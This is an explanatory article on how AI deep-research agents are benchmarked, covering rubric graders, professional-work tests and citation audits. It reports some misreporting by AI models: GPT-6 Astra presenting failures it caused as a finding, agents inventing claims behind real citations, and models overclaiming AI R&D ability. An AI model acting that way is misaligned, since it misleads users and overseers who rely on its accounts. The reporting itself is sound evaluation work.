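When there was more distracting material, the model missed more of the evidence. But its reports followed instructions as well as before and scored slightly higher for depth, so someone who read only the reports would hardly have noticed that more evidence was missing.

The fourth measure, which Xie, Xiong and colleagues call factual accuracy, checks whether cited sources support a report's claims, as citation audits do, so a report that faithfully repeats an outdated page gets full marks. *DRACO* instead defines accuracy as agreement with facts that an expert listed in advance. Accuracy scores from different tests may therefore measure different things.

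A fixed collection of documents is useful only if it resembles the web. On a subset of the English tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 57.1 with the fixed documents and 57.8 with live search, and a Qwen model averaged 48.3 and 48.0. Scores on individual measures differed more. For example, the share of necessary sources that the Qwen model cited was 8 points lower with live search.

*DRBench* (2025), by researchers at the software company ServiceNow and several universities, tests agents on questions that combine the web with a company's own files, as employees' questions often do. Its companies are invented, and their emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides contain relevant facts, plausible distractions and padding. The 100 tasks have 1,093 facts in total that good reports should contain. OpenAI's agent, running on GPT-5, did best when it received the files directly. It found 42% of the facts,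 yet a model grader gave its reports 93% for quality, an average of six ratings, one of them for completeness. The grader probably could not detect what was missing, and a user would have the same difficulty.

The 42% comes from strict scoring. One expected fact was that 85% of a grocer's transactions involved a loyalty account as of the second quarter of 2024. A report that gave the percentage without the date got no credit, although many readers would have found it useful. Other failures were more serious. One question asked how the grocer could use a food safety regulation called FSMA 204 to gain customers' trust. The company's files did not mention the regulation, so the agents needed to look it up, but they searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" and none of them found the relevant text.

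### Measuring how much of a subject a report covers

*DRBench Pro*, by a different team (Huang and colleagues), uses far more criteria. The researchers started from 48 Wikipedia articles, followed links up to three steps outward and turned the links they kept into criteria. This gave them 144 questions and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per question. The agent sees only a general research question. Breadth (*B*) measures how well its report covers the main branches of the subject, and depth (*D*) measures how far it follows chains of related facts. Overall coverage is √(*BD*), so a report with 20% breadth and 80% depth scores 40%, not the 50% a simple average would give. Claude Opus 5, the leader at 57%, averaged 53% for breadth and 62% for depth.

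The benchmark measures something closer to encyclopedic knowledge than to professional judgment, although its full title describes it as one for professional agents. It also doesn't penalize false or irrelevant statements. An official with a meeting in an hour may prefer a report with 30 well-chosen points to one with 200.

Scores also depend on which model was used to write the test. Claude Opus 4.8 selected the links and wrote the criteria, which may have favored Claude Opus 5. To check this, Huang and colleagues rebuilt part of the benchmark with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, and compared ten cases. Claude Opus 5 stayed first, but its average fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points. With only ten cases, the smaller lead could be due to chance. The drop of almost 17 points in Claude Opus 5's score is harder to attribute to chance, and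 it makes it hard to treat 56.8% as an absolute measure of what the model can cover.

### How far model graders agree with people

Language models assign nearly all of these scores. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as graders, one of them in two modes. In most cases, they checked whether the grader preferred the same text as people did. The texts included research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and creative writing, and averaged about 9,200 tokens, while earlier tests of graders had mostly used texts of a few hundred tokens.

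Each grader compared pairs of texts in up to four ways: unaided, with a rubric, with a reference text, or with both. Across all 32 combinations, the graders agreed with people 56.4% of the time on average, while guessing would give about 50%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference text, reached 67.4%. These figures count refusals and texts too long for the grader as errors, so they slightly understate agreement on the comparisons the graders completed.

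Rubrics brought graders much closer to expert judgment on DeepResearch Bench, a set of PhD-level questions that experts wrote in 22 fields. In the part that Chen and colleagues used, three experts had scored each of 200 reports for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. Graders agreed with the experts on 55% of comparisons without a rubric and 71% with one. The experts agreed with each other only 68.44% of the time, according to the original paper, which is close to the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues found among their experts. The graders' 71% is not directly comparable, because it measures agreement with the average of the experts' scores, which is more stable than one expert's opinion. Still, no grader can agree with every expert if the experts disagree with each other on about three comparisons in ten.

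The graders did worse on 640 reports that kept their original tables, figures and layout, which people had judged on structure, presentation and bias. They agreed with people on 45% of comparisons on average, and on 48% with a rubric. Guessing would also score below 50%, because a grader had to match any ties.

Long reports can mislead AI graders by covering a lot of ground. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report of about 12,000 tokens mostly covered software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. Another report mostly described the wrong technology, one with a similar function, and Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. The order of texts can also affect AI graders' choices. When researchers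 swapped the order of the two medical reviews in each pair, GPT-5.2 changed its choice 56% of the time and Kimi K2.6 did so 23% of the time.

Graders are much more reliable on narrow questions. In a check of 264 statements for *DRBench*, the model grader agreed with people more than 91% of the time on whether a statement matched one of the expected facts. A rubric replaces a single judgment of a report's quality with dozens of checks like this one. The expert who decides what belongs in the rubric then makes many of the difficult judgments.

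The choice of grader has a large effect on scores, even with a detailed rubric. The table shows the results when Perplexity's researchers had three models grade the agents in *DRACO*.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 as grader | Gemini 3 Pro as grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (on Claude Opus 4.6) | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity (on Claude Opus 4.5) | 43.3 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
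| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| Google's agent | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's agent (on o3) | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 31.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI's agent (on o4-mini) | 25.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

The winner's score ranges from 50.4 to 75.5 depending on the grader. The top four keep their order under every grader, while o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 change places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two plain Claude models 10 and 12 points more than Gemini 3 Pro did, but gave Google's agent only 2 points more and the o3 agent 3 points fewer. This could be bias towards related models, which Xie, Xiong and colleagues also suspect in their results. The published margin of ±0.3 points for Perplexity's 70.5 covers only the variation between five grading runs by the same model, so it doesn't account for mistakes the model repeats in every run.

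Fairly unreliable graders can still produce stable rankings because benchmarks average over many reports. Suppose one agent writes the better report on each of 100 tasks, and a grader picks the better report only 60% of the time. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the better agent will win a majority of the comparisons about 97% of the time. But if the grader favors long reports or models from its own family, adding more tasks does not correct that bias.

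### What a score means for the person who asked

These rankings can help someone choose between products, especially when independent tests and different graders agree. But the official has only one report, and a benchmark average can't show whether that report is good. Averages also hide differences between subjects. In *DRACO*, Perplexity's leading agent scored 90% on law and 63% on technology.

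The same agent passed 66% of the accuracy criteria. Each task had about 20, so a typical report omitted or misstated about seven things that experts had expected. The official may already know some of them or have no use for them. But the official does not have the rubric, so finding the ones that matter means checking the report against its sources and looking for what it left out.

None of these scores measures how long it takes to correct a report. A wrong date and a false comparison between London and Stockholm might each lower a report's score by ten points. The official could correct the date in a minute, but the false comparison might undermine the whole recommendation and take an afternoon to redo. The scores in *DRACO* also cover only a single exchange, with no clarifying questions or follow-ups. In practice, the official could ask for a second draft, which might be much better than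 the first.

Success on benchmarks also does not guarantee work that an employer would accept. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

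## How close agents come to finished professional work

A client who has paid for a report uses it, asks for changes or sends it back, rather than scoring it criterion by criterion. Several tests now evaluate AI work in roughly this way, by comparing it with a professional's work or asking whether an employer would accept it. Depending on the test, agents either match professionals most of the time or fail about five projects in six.

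### Hours are a weak guide to difficulty

When OpenAI launched its agent in February 2025, it published success rates on expert-level tasks, grouped by estimated economic value and by the estimated hours a person would need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes*, the agent succeeded on almost 20% of tasks with low economic value but about 9% of those with high value. Length made less difference, as the agent completed over 20% of tasks that would take a person one to three hours and 13% to 14% of those that would take four hours or more, with no clear decline past four hours.

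The rates are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. If every hour of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, an agent that completed 20% of two-hour tasks would complete 4% of four-hour tasks and about 0.2% of eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's agent did far better than that on the long tasks, so the extra hours must have added little difficulty for it.

Success may have fallen more steeply with a task's value than with the time it takes because some long tasks are mostly reading, which can be simple for an agent even when it takes a person days. Collecting traffic counts from 30 city websites might take the transport official two days, but an agent only has to repeat the same few steps 30 times. An experienced adviser might take an hour to decide whether the official's city should charge drivers, given its bus network and its politics. That hour is worth more than the two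 days of collecting, and no web page contains the answer.

Errors in the estimates could also explain part of the pattern. If the experts often guessed four hours for tasks that take two, the groups would overlap and the difference between them would shrink. Either way, a task's length in human hours is a good measure of how much time an agent could save, but on this evidence it doesn't reliably predict whether the agent will succeed.

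### A research group tests AI on its own work

Epoch AI has tested how much of its own work AI can do. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, first gave AI agents some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. In October 2026 the group published a larger test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

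In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers graded the agents' work by hand, using rubrics based on what they expect from employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the agent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

No model met the employee standard on any task in Hong's November test. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but they tied on Epoch's tasks. A small difference on the index therefore gives little idea of which model will do better work for a particular employer.

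Another employer might also get a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, but finds it weak at software engineering. Epoch's test is much smaller, with one attempt at each of about a dozen tasks, so a few unlucky runs could account for part of a 17-point gap.

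A score of 82% doesn't mean a model has done 82% of the job, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fixing this mistake would require rerunning the experiment.

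The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In November, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as Epoch would expect from a contractor, but not as well as it would expect from an employee. That level is useful because organizations pay contractors for such work and check what they deliver.

Agents did worse on open-ended work. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still made a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple one. On the research tasks in November, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

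This last fault matters for any system meant to check its own drafts. An agent that cannot recognize a colleague's better version has no basis for revising its own, however many rounds of revision the software allows. The same fault would also explain why the models kept their first attempts.

Epoch's choice of tasks makes the headline result look somewhat worse for AI. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops every task that models learn to do, the list will always consist of tasks they fail. The number of tasks removed is a better measure of progress, and by late October it was one.

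### GDPval: one document against another

OpenAI designed GDPval to cover much more of the economy than Epoch's test, which covers one small employer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) takes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and bases the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks. OpenAI has released 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

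The deliverables are documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar files. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled deliverables, one from a model and one from a human professional, and ranks them. Each comparison counts as a win, tie or loss for the model.

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in OpenAI's first results, published in September 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that its win rate depended heavily on file type. Claude won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint presentations and 46% for PDFs, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Claude was particularly good at visual presentation, which plain text hardly allows, so layout probably won it some comparisons it would have lost on content alone. GPT-5 was more accurate and lost more often because of formatting.

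By December 2025, experts were rating GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons, according to Arora (2025) in *GDPVAL*.

The experts often disagree about which deliverable is better. Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, discussed the finding that two people judging the same pair preferred the same deliverable only about 70% of the time. If judges are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, 70% agreement implies that each picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time. A model's win rate would then range only from about 18%, if its work were worse on every task, to about 82%, if its work were better on every task.

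A win rate also counts all losses equally. Catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer, recommending fraud or suggesting something physically dangerous, caused 2.7% of the AI's losses. For a model that loses half its comparisons, that is about one task in 75. A firm that delegates 75 tasks a week would have to catch about one such error a week, and checking only the drafts that look weak would not be enough.

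The newest rankings on GDPval tasks no longer compare models with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R* is a rating. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. By this formula, Opus 5.5 would beat either of them only about 51% of the time. It would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that fixes the scale at 1600, about 82% of the time. Since no human professional has a rating on this scale, the leaderboard can show which model is best but not how often its work would beat a professional's.

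### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reports that 358 freelancers supplied the projects, which were worth $144,000 in total. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and cost $600.

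The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists 3D models, architecture, video, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps among the projects that agents must complete in full. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's version and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

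When the benchmark was released in late 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Nearly half of the failures were poor-quality work, and more than a third were incomplete or malformed. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 4.17% for the earlier leader, Opus 4.6. The newer models also ran in better software, which may account for some of the increase. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the best agent can probably now automate more than 16.1% of the projects.

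The table compares the three tests.

| | Epoch's own tasks | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Research, design and data tools at one organization | Deliverables from 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 fields |
| Number of tasks | 11 (October 2026) | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average human time | Not stated | About 7 hours | About 25 hours |
| Condition for success | Meets every requirement for an employee's work | A professional rates it as good as or better than a colleague's | At least as good as a paid freelancer's |
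| Result | No task passed; best average about 82% of requirements | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

The type of work probably explains more of the difference between 70.9% on GDPval and 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index than a stricter standard does, since both compare AI work with a professional's. GDPval mostly asks for files that a language model can produce by writing text or code. A freelance project might be an architectural model or an animated video, for which an agent has to operate design software and notice when a wall is in the wrong place or the sound is out of sync with the picture. Agents are improving at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

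Larger projects also give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose a client will reject a five-part project if any part is bad, and an agent gets each part right 70% of the time. If the parts are independent, the agent completes the whole project only 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). It could therefore score about 70% on a test of the parts and 17% on a test of whole projects. The real tests differ in too many ways for this to be a full explanation, but it shows that both results can be accurate.

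For cited reports, GDPval is a closer comparison than the Remote Labor Index, because reports are documents and rarely require animation. But its tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model does not have to negotiate with anyone. On the podcast, the economist Andrey Fradkin argued that even if AI can produce every report and presentation, much of knowledge work is coordination between people, largely in meetings. A policy adviser, for example, has to learn what the minister will accept before the report is worth writing. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests that part of the job.

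Kan and colleagues object to GDPval for a different reason. They argue that choosing occupations by their share of GDP includes many tasks that do not justify the price of the strongest models, and that tests of the best models should concentrate on fields where those models will matter most. That is reasonable for comparing new models, but measuring how much ordinary office work AI can do still requires testing it on ordinary occupations.

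### Kosmos: six months of science in a day

Some developers claim that their agents can do far more than the 7 or 25 hours of work in an average task in these tests. In November 2025, Edison Scientific released Kosmos, a system that takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. It repeatedly analyzes the data, searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. About 200 separate agent runs share a record of what the system has learned, which its developers call a world model. On average, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code before it writes its reports, which cite a paper or a piece of code for every statement.

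The developers, Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, estimated in two ways how long a full run's work would take a person. They asked scientists who had worked with them how long the same research would have taken, and the average answer was 6.14 months. They also calculated the time from the amount of work in a run, assuming 15 minutes per paper and two hours per data analysis. At those rates, 1,500 papers take 375 hours and roughly 166 analyses take another 332, for a total of about 707 hours, or 4.1 months of full-time work.

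The two estimates are fairly close, but this offers limited reassurance because nobody timed a scientist on the same problem, and the scientists who answered were collaborators looking back at a result they already had. The count has the same weakness as Google's calculation from reading time, because a person would not have read 1,500 papers. A scientist who chose the 150 most relevant ones would need about 370 hours, or 2.1 months, and might also have skipped some of the analyses. Two months of work in 12 hours would still be remarkable, but changing the assumption about how many papers a scientist would read cuts the estimate by half.

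For accuracy, independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The kind of statement made a large difference:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis and interpretation | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |

Nineteen statements are too few for a precise rate, but the weakest category is the one containing the conclusions. A scientist deciding what to study next relies mainly on the interpretation, and would have to check it against the analyses before spending months in a laboratory on it. Edison Scientific itself warned that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that its staff often run it several times on the same question. The six-month figure does not include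 the time needed to sort through those runs.

The developers also presented seven discoveries, three of which reproduced results that human scientists had already reached but that Kosmos had not accessed during its run. These matches are better evidence than a survey because the scientists reached the results independently. They show that a run can produce a finding worth months of work, but not how often, since the developers selected the seven examples.

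AI looks less capable of original research when tested against a fixed target. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) had recent models try to invent a technique for training AI that would match one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test used only one human technique for comparison, and results in machine learning may not carry over to biology. But unlike a count of papers read and code executed, which measures only the amount of work done, the test measured the quality of the result.

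### otto-SR: twelve reviews in two days

A systematic review answers a question, usually a medical one, by finding every relevant study according to rules that the reviewers set in advance. Two people typically screen thousands of abstracts independently, extract data from the studies that qualify and combine the results statistically. The procedure is slow because it is meant to leave little to individual judgment, which also makes it well suited to automation.

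Christian Cao and colleagues presented a system called otto-SR in their 2025 preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. They used it to reproduce and update all 12 reviews in one issue from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous medical reviews. This took two days, and the researchers estimated that the same work would take humans about 12 work-years.

That is one work-year per review, a general figure for how long reviews take and not a measurement of these 12. Reviews often take more than a year from start to publication, but part of that time is spent waiting, and few of the people involved work on a single review full-time. otto-SR could also reuse the original reviews' questions and rules for including studies. A team starting a new review would have to choose these itself.

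The accuracy checks are much stronger than those for Kosmos, because a systematic review contains many small decisions with answers that others can verify. The researchers compared otto-SR with the usual pairs of human reviewers:

| Measure | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies correctly kept (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies correctly excluded (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
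| Data correctly extracted | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about 3 eligible studies and the human reviewers about 18. But otto-SR would also keep about 208 ineligible records, compared with 188 for the human reviewers. Most of the records either keeps at this stage are therefore ineligible, and a person or a program has to remove them later by reading the full papers.

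In the Cochrane reviews, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies and found a median of two eligible studies that the original authors had probably missed. The new analyses made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed the significance of a result in one. So up to 3 of the 12 reviews might now lead a doctor to act differently. If the system is right, that is a strong argument for updating reviews this way. But a specialist has to read the added studies and decide whether they belong before anyone changes a treatment, and the two days do not include that work.

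## Where errors enter a report and how often

Agents cite real pages that don't support their claims more often than they invent references, although invented references attract the most attention. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited reports by 14 models and found that at least 94% of the links from each of the 11 commercial models worked. The linked pages did not support 23% to 61% of the claims attached to them, depending on the model. Other errors happen earlier, while the agent is still searching, and many leave no trace in the finished text.

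### Errors during the search

An agent's first mistake may be to misread the request. Suppose the transport official asks only about cities with fewer than a million people, and the agent writes a report mainly about London and Singapore. Every sentence may be true, but the official cannot use the report. An agent may also understand the request at first but stray from it as it gathers evidence, which Yu and colleagues call goal drifting. They had GPT-5 look for this and two other kinds of error in the records of 100 runs by each of two open research agents.

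| Error | Open Deep Research (on GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (on Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Ignores conflicts between sources or leans too heavily on one | 10 | 23 |
| Makes claims that the evidence does not support | 25 | 80 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Some runs contain several errors, so the columns add up to more than 100. GPT-5 also powered Open Deep Research, so it was judging its own output there. The agents differ in both software and model, and it is unclear which explains the gap. They failed in nearly opposite ways, with one tending to lose track of the user's request and the other filling gaps with unsupported claims.

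Poor search terms are a common problem on questions with short answers. On 100 BrowseComp questions, they affected 47 runs by an open MiroThinker model and 41 by GPT-5 mini. In one run, an agent trying to identify a band and a video searched for bands with "Saint" in their names, videos about a mother's grief and various national tragedies. It never opened a page that might have narrowed the search, and it eventually gave up. GPT-5 mini also tended to stop too early, doing so on 75 of 100 questions in a Chinese test, compared with one for MiroThinker.

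Even a good query can lead to a page the agent cannot open. Websites blocked MiroThinker in 392 of its 4,666 steps on BrowseComp, or about 8%. If a city's official evaluation is behind such a block, the agent may have to rely on a newspaper's summary, or may never learn what the evaluation contains. But agents often recover from failed steps. On GAIA, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained a technical error, such as using the wrong tool, and it still answered 63% of the questions correctly.

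The pages an agent does open may be outdated, one-sided or wrong. The official's agent might find a forecast made before a congestion charge began and report it as a measured result. When Xie and colleagues removed such misleading pages from the document sets for 20 tasks in *DR3-Eval*, every model they tested did much better.

One report in Yu and colleagues' collection combines several errors. The user wanted evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have significant, measurable effects on its region. A search result put direct spending connected with Rapid City's airport at $295 million, but the report gave $153 million without mentioning the difference. The agent also misapplied the two rates it quoted for estimating jobs. At 0.0114 or 0.005 jobs per departing seat, 500,000 seats would give 5,700 or 2,500 jobs, but the report gave 1,560. It also included precise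 figures from several studies that the agent could not open, and cited internal placeholders as sources. A quick reader might well have trusted the report anyway, because it stayed on the question and included evidence against the hypothesis.

### Errors between the page and the report

When several agents share the work, information passes from a web page to a search summary, then to research notes, and then to the report. Each agent along the way can change a claim or lose its source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced these errors in the three systems that led the open-source ranking for DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

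They ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per question from each kind of agent, which gave 110 to 200 sentences for most of them. They skipped sentences that needed no citation and compared each of the others only with the material the agent had received. They treated that material as correct, so an agent was not marked wrong for accurately repeating a mistake in it.

For each sentence, GPT-5 mini copies every passage in the input that supports it. A series of checks then assigns the sentence to the first category that fits.

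| Error | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The passages do not fully support the sentence | A researcher agent invented a scheduling feature for Google's cloud software, complete with commands, and cited the real documentation |
| Uncited input | Without the passages that lack a source, the rest no longer support the sentence | A lead agent took a claim about how AI models weigh market data from a note with no source |
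| Uncited output | The sentence has no citation, although its input did | A lead agent repeated a point from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation |
| Insufficient citations | The sources that the sentence cites do not cover all of it | A researcher agent cited a press release for PwC's $1 billion investment in AI and for its share of annual income, but the release gives only the first |

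The last kind includes citations attached to the wrong claim. To check the method, people classified 50 sentences by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs for 76% of them, so the rates below are approximate.

| Sentences or snippets with a mistake (%) | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Search summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
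| Research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| First draft by a separate agent | none | 61.6 | none |
| Lead agent's final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Summarizing several pages together is much riskier than summarizing one, which is fairly safe. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize each page of search results separately, while AI-Q summarizes all the results for a query together. In one run, AI-Q's search tool summarized articles about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment to share tracking data with NASA and allies, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to the articles. The lead agent then reworded it more cautiously, so a reader would find a moderate claim with links to real, relevant articles that do not contain it.

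Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors backwards from the final reports. For each sentence that its citations didn't support, they checked the lead agent first. If it had handled its input correctly, they checked the agent that had supplied the passage, and so on until they found a mistake or reached the original page. The lead agent was responsible for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit.

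A perfect lead agent might remove fewer than 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, because the tracing stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the lead agent then omits the citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the lead agent, but the claim would still be false if the citation were restored.

Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The unsupported sentences are not all false. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's lead agent were citation errors, in which the claim matched the agent's input but the reader could not trace it properly. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's own internal notes, which are no use to a reader. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious, because 95% of them were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source.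 It runs entirely on a small open model, while the lead agents in the other two systems use GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. Even so, its reports scored about as well for quality as MS-Agent's.

### What citation audits found in 2025 and 2026

An earlier audit covered commercial products. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to several of them and published results as of 27 August 2025. For every statement in a report, they recorded which sources it cited and which sources actually supported it. From these records they calculated, among other measures:

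citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

| Deep research product (August 2025) | Citation accuracy (%) | Unsupported statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 79.1 | 12.5 |
| You.com | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 90.2 |
| Perplexity | 58.0 | 97.5 |
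| Gemini | 50.3 | 53.6 |

The two measures can differ widely because a product that cites little can still cite accurately. Perplexity averaged only one citation for every five statements. The unsupported rates are probably somewhat too high because the audit excluded the source pages that did not load, about 15% of the total. The judgments were also made by a model and correlated only moderately with people's judgments (0.62). For Gemini, the paper's text gives a citation accuracy of 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table.

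In 2026, Onweller and colleagues at PwC put different models into the same research agent and gave it 130 questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link works (%) | Page is relevant (%) | Page supports the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
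| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Comparing the two audits suggests that links have become more reliable, but not that the linked pages support claims more often. The comparison is rough because one audit tested finished products and the other tested models in a custom agent. Newer models did not consistently score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The 2026 audit also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so it may have penalized models for claims the citation was not meant to cover. Neither audit includes the leading models of late 2026. Agents have improved most clearly since 2025 at finding information, and the best now answer most BrowseComp questions correctly.

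More searching made the citations less accurate. When GPT-5.4 was limited to two tool calls, the pages it cited supported 79% of its claims. That figure fell to 46% with ten calls and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 74% and then 58%. The shares of links that worked and of cited pages that were relevant both stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when combining many of them. An agent with two calls may also make fewer and simpler claims, which would account for part of the drop.

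Agents also miss key points when they search too little. In *DR3-Eval*, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 32% of the key points with one round of searching and 45% with five, but only 38% with seven. Asking for a more thorough report may therefore produce one that covers more but needs more checking per claim.

### When the citation is right and the report is wrong

A citation audit checks whether a source supports a sentence, so it can miss errors in the source itself. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true version and a plausible false one, and each version came with a source that supported it. As the researchers replaced more of the true claims with false ones, the citation score from DeepResearch Bench stayed the same, because every claim still matched its source. Scores from the paper's own factuality check, which does not use the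 citations and searches the web for independent evidence, fell steadily.

Outdated reports cause the same difficulty. Ben Avraham and colleagues generated three reports for each of 20 questions on fast-changing subjects, with information up to December 2025, January 2025 and January 2024. One question was about the deadline for ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations. A report with year-old information could describe the law accurately and cite it correctly but would miss the deal that ByteDance signed in mid-December 2025. On DeepResearch Bench, the current and year-old reports both scored 50.0 for comprehensiveness. On a checklist that an agent compiled from up-to-date sources, the current reports scored 79, the year-old reports 45 and the oldest reports 22.

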